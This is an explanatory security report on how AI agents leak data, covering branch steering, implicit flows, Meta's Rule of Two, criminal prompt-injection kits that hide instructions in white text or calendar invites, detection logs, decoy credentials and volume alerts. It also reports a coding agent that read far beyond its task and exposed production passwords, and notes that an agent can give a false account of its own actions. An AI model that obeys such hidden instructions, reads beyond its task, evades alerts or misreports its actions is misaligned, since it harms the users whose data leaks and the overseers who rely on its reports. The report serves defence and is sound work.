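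An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. If the plan tells the agent to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. Of the 74 attacks tested in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), 65 succeeded against the CaMeL-style agent and 67 against an ordinary one. Foerster and colleagues gave the CaMeL-style agent no rules about data. They argue that such rules are hard to write for clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the cursor.

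### What a yes or no gives away

Suppose Dana tells the assistant to accept a supplier's offer if it is below the company's highest price and decline it otherwise. Both replies are fixed sentences that don't contain the highest price. But a supplier who offers 500,000 and gets a refusal learns that the highest price is at most 500,000. By halving the range with each offer, the supplier can find any whole-number price up to a million in 20 offers, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

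Researchers call this an *implicit flow*. The information is in the choice of reply, so software that labels only the text will miss it. Blocking a reply can also leak data if a supplier who normally gets an answer within a minute can infer something from the lack of one.

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can stop direct flows of confidential data, but they acknowledge that someone who sees which tools an agent calls may still learn a limited amount. They consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything confidential. Dana's assistant, for example, could never answer a supplier after checking a contract. Companies therefore also need to limit how many times someone can exploit the remaining leak. If the assistant refers a supplier to Dana after the third offer, the supplier can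 learn at most three bits, which still leaves about 125,000 possible prices.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A company that can't label its data can use a coarser rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the following in one session:

- processing untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change something or communicate externally

This is close to the lethal trifecta, but the last item also covers harm that stays inside the company, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three in one session has to work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

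For a mail assistant much like Dana's, one of Meta's options is to send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent could also browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files in the same session.

The rule needs no labels on individual documents, but it blocks more work than IFC because it restricts an agent based on what the agent could read. GitHub's labels restrict an agent only after it has read both untrusted and private content. A new session resets the agent only if no injected instruction remains in its memory.

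Like the trifecta test, the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges.

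## How often does this happen in practice, and how would a victim know?

Nobody knows what share of AI agents leak data. The public record consists of researchers' demonstrations, thefts by criminals, and accidents without an attacker.

### What the demonstrations prove

Demonstrations are the best-documented cases. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reports that Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools in August 2025. By mid-month the series had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

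Researchers' reports, such as the Copilot disclosures, are strong evidence that the attacks work, because vendors often confirm them by issuing a fix. But the number of reports depends on how many researchers are looking, so it is a poor guide to how often criminals attack.

Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* compares 16 research cases with 20 real incidents. Some of its categories are much closer to real crime than others:

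| Type of case | Research | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled output, such as images that carry data | 5 | 0 |
| Injection through retrieved content | 3 | 2 |
| Abuse of an agent's tools | 3 | 3 |
| Overly broad access | 2 | 2 |
| Compromised software or platforms | 2 | 4 |
| Leaks through logs and transcripts | 0 | 2 |

Intrinsec picked prominent cases, so its counts don't measure how often these incidents happen. Its "real" injection incidents also include a marketing trick in which companies put prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make assistants remember and recommend those companies. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Intrinsec concludes that many of the real harms came from ordinary break-ins combined with overly broad access.

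### What criminals have stolen

The evidence for credential theft is strong. In the Drift and Context.ai cases, the vendors admitted the intrusions and affected customers investigated their own systems.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a theft in which AI agents played a more direct part. In August 2025, someone published malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool with about four million downloads a week. The malware ran when a developer installed the package, and used AI coding agents already on the machine to help find keys. The malware gave the agents instructions directly, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection.

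The evidence that criminals steal data through prompt injection is much weaker. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection. It draws on Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which describes tools for sale on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. These tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions.

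One tool hides instructions for an AI agent in white text on a white background. Another puts them in a meeting invitation, which appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. The instructions tell the agent to upload data and then delete the prompt. Criminals also plan to hide instructions in the image descriptions of online advertisements, where an agent could read them while visiting an otherwise legitimate website.

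An advertised tool isn't evidence of a successful theft. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the text that one such tool hides in a PDF. It says most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation. It also suggests that criminals have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people works so well. Proofpoint sells email security and could gain from overstating the threat, which makes its caution more credible.

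Google looked for prompt injection attacks on the public web, using an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software searched for typical injection phrases, Gemini classified the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Many matches were articles about prompt injection. The actual injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published.

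Google searched an archive of web pages for typical injection phrases and reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could represent a small number of pages. The archive also omits most social media and contains no private email, the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used. The search could also miss attackers who avoid the typical phrases, as Aim's researchers did.

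Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint published evidence of live injections in the same week. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also covers injections found on the web. Proofpoint recounts a Unit 42 case in which a scam page contained instructions meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. This was fraud against the reviewer and involved no data theft.

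Legitimate companies also inject prompts. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. The company said in December that it would stop. An agent that complied would have disclosed its user's data to a well-known company whose domain might be on many allowlists.

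### What Verizon counts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mainly from November 2024 to October 2025. It gives no figure for how many involved service accounts or other machine identities. It advises companies to pay special attention to these accounts, based on a forecast that attackers will probably use them in a "potential agentic AI future".

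Verizon attributes many of the cloud breaches through suppliers that made the news in 2025, including Drift, to weak authentication or to users and service accounts with more access than they needed. In suppliers' cloud environments, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions that a research partner found.

Two of Verizon's other figures are easy to misread as measures of token theft:

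- Suppliers played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This includes break-ins through a flaw in a supplier's software.
- Attackers used stolen credentials to get in at the start of 13% of breaches, and at some stage in 39%. Both figures exclude breaches caused by errors or insider misuse, and neither separates people's accounts from software's.

Verizon counts a breach only when somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised party, so its data excludes leaks that nobody noticed. The main data also ends before the Vercel breach and ReLeak.

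In a survey by the security company Sophos, weak management of machine identities, such as keys left in code and forgotten service accounts, was the second most common reason respondents gave for a breach, at 40.6%, according to ASIS International. Human error came first at 42.7%. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, and a security vendor's survey collected their opinions, so the figure doesn't mean that machine identities caused 40.6% of breaches.

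### Leaks without an attacker

Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding agent that accidentally exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The agent couldn't find a configuration file it needed, so it read far more of the computer's settings than the task required. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, leaking production passwords and tokens for personnel systems. Udinmwen blames the repetition on agents' lack of institutional memory, which lets them ignore past warnings.

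TechRadar labels the story with the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which suggests that a company with something to sell supplied the account. The agent's "confession" is also weak evidence by itself, because a model can write a plausible but false account of its own actions. An investigator needs the record of what the agent read and sent.

The behaviour is easy to reproduce, though. The blogger Kevin Roleke put realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to their model providers. When he asked them to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. The request all but asked them to open configuration files, and the secrets went only to the providers. But a company can't control a password once it is in a provider's records,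 so it should replace it.

OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian's finding that code changes made with AI help leaked secrets at twice the rate of those by human developers in 2025. AI may not have caused the higher rate, since developers who use it may work on different projects. Nearly 29 million secrets were leaked publicly that year, up 34%, including those leaked by people working without AI.

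Radware's *The New .env* reports finding database passwords and API keys that developers had written into instruction files for coding agents and published with their code. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. A check of only the usual files would therefore miss most of these leaks.

Employees also expose data by pasting it into AI services their company hasn't approved. This was the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data loss prevention records, and its share was four times that of the year before. Employees most often submitted source code. The records cover policy violations that software detected, so they are good evidence that the habit is common but don't show how often anyone misused the data.

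### Why "no known exploitation" is weak evidence

When vendors and researchers announce a flaw, they often say they know of no real attacks, but a victim may have had no reason to investigate. In EchoLeak, the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft, so only traffic to a trusted service would have passed through a customer's firewall. A thief with a valid OAuth token looks like an approved app. The AI's answer can also look normal to the user, as it did in 95% of Lan's successful attacks.

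Suppose each theft has an independent probability $d$ that someone discovers and reports it. The probability that $n$ thefts produce no report is

$$(1-d)^n$$

Ten thefts would all go unreported about 60% of the time if $d$ is 5%, but only about once in a thousand times if $d$ is 50%. The value of the assurance therefore depends on how thoroughly the vendor looked. Customers should ask which logs the vendor searched, how far back those logs went, and whether they would have recorded the attack.

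A lack of reported incidents is better evidence against large extortion campaigns than against small thefts. Extortionists have to contact their victims, so a large campaign would probably become known, but a competitor who steals a single contract price has every reason to keep quiet. Verizon warns that insider theft is hard to detect in real time because insiders often use access they legitimately have. An agent that follows injected instructions is hard to detect for the same reason.

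### The records an investigator needs

Suppose a supplier's offer suddenly matches the highest price Dana's company would pay. To find out whether the mail assistant leaked the price, an investigator needs these records:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Content the model read, and where it came from | The email or page that contained the instructions |
| Tool calls, with full arguments and results | The data the agent fetched and sent |
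| Identity, token and network address behind each request | Whose authority the request used, and from where |
| Outbound web addresses and DNS lookups | Where the data went |
| Number of queries and records returned | Whether someone copied data in bulk |

The investigator can search the tool calls for the price. If it appears in a web address, the session's other records should show the mailbox search that found it and the stranger's email that prompted that search. If the agent encoded the price, the investigator's search won't find it, and they have to look for unfamiliar destinations instead.

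A stolen token leaves different traces. The mail provider's log shows someone reading Dana's mailbox, but the assistant's log has no matching tool call. A company can compare the two logs automatically and investigate any access that appears only in the provider's. This works only if the assistant logs every call and the two logs have shared request numbers or accurate timestamps.

Software outside the agent should write these records, so that an injected instruction can't alter them. It should also save the content as the model read it, because the calendar attack that Proofpoint found tries to delete its own instructions, and a website like Ayush Paul's hides its instructions from human visitors.

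Such detailed logs become a target themselves. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes research that found real credentials in publicly available records of agents' work. A company should restrict who can read its logs, delete them after a set period, and replace each known password in them with a code computed using a secret key. An investigator with that key can still check whether a particular password was sent out, but a thief who steals only the logs can't read the password.

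### What cloud and AI providers record

Companies often discover after an incident that nobody had turned on the log they need. Amazon's CloudTrail records administrative actions by default, but customers have to enable and pay for records of who read individual stored files. Google Cloud also leaves most of its data access logs off by default. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, saves prompts and answers for the customer only if the customer turns that on.

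Microsoft's audit log for Copilot identifies the user and the files Copilot consulted, but investigators have to retrieve the text of the conversation through separate compliance tools. Salesforce sells much of its detailed activity logging as an add-on. AI providers generally offer audit logs and conversation export tools only to business customers, often those on the most expensive plans. Developers who call a model through an API should keep their own copies of its inputs and outputs. The provider may store them for a while to detect abuse, but the developer can't count on getting them back.

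Even a customer with every available log can't see the requests that Microsoft's own servers sent in the Copilot attacks.

### Decoys and volume alerts

A *decoy credential*, or canary token, is a fake key that no one has a legitimate reason to use. A company might leave one in a mailbox or a configuration file and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If each location has a different decoy, the alarm also shows where the thief found it.

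The security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, describes a large test of this method. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos submitted about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials to popular AI services. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had compromised some providers and that companies selling model access through marketplaces had read customers' prompts without authorisation. A login attempt is stronger evidence than an opened address, which an automated link scanner might have visited, because it means that someone, or someone's software, extracted the key and tried it.

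Decoys detect the use of stolen data, so the alarm may come long after the theft. It may not come at all if the thief never tries the decoy. Suppose a company hides 5 decoys among 95 real keys, and a thief steals all 100 and tries 20 at random. The probability of hitting at least one decoy is

$$1 - \frac{80 \cdot 79 \cdot 78 \cdot 77 \cdot 76}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 68\%$$

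Decoy keys won't catch a thief who wants only Dana's contract price, because that thief won't try any keys. They can also catch accidents, because an agent that runs into an error may try whatever credentials it finds. The company then learns that the agent is reading files it shouldn't before the agent tries a real password.

*Volume alerts* flag unusual amounts of activity, such as an agent that normally reads 100 records a day reading 10,000. They detect bulk copying well but are unlikely to catch the theft of a single price, which might add one search and one web request to a normal day. A patient thief can also stay below the limit. If the alert is set at 500 records a day, a thief could take 350 on top of the agent's usual 100 and have 10,000 within 29 days.

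An alert for unusual kinds of request can work sooner. Days before the export at Cloudflare, the thief using Drift's access listed record types and counted support cases. Drift is a website chat tool with little reason to do either, so such an alert could have caught the thief then.
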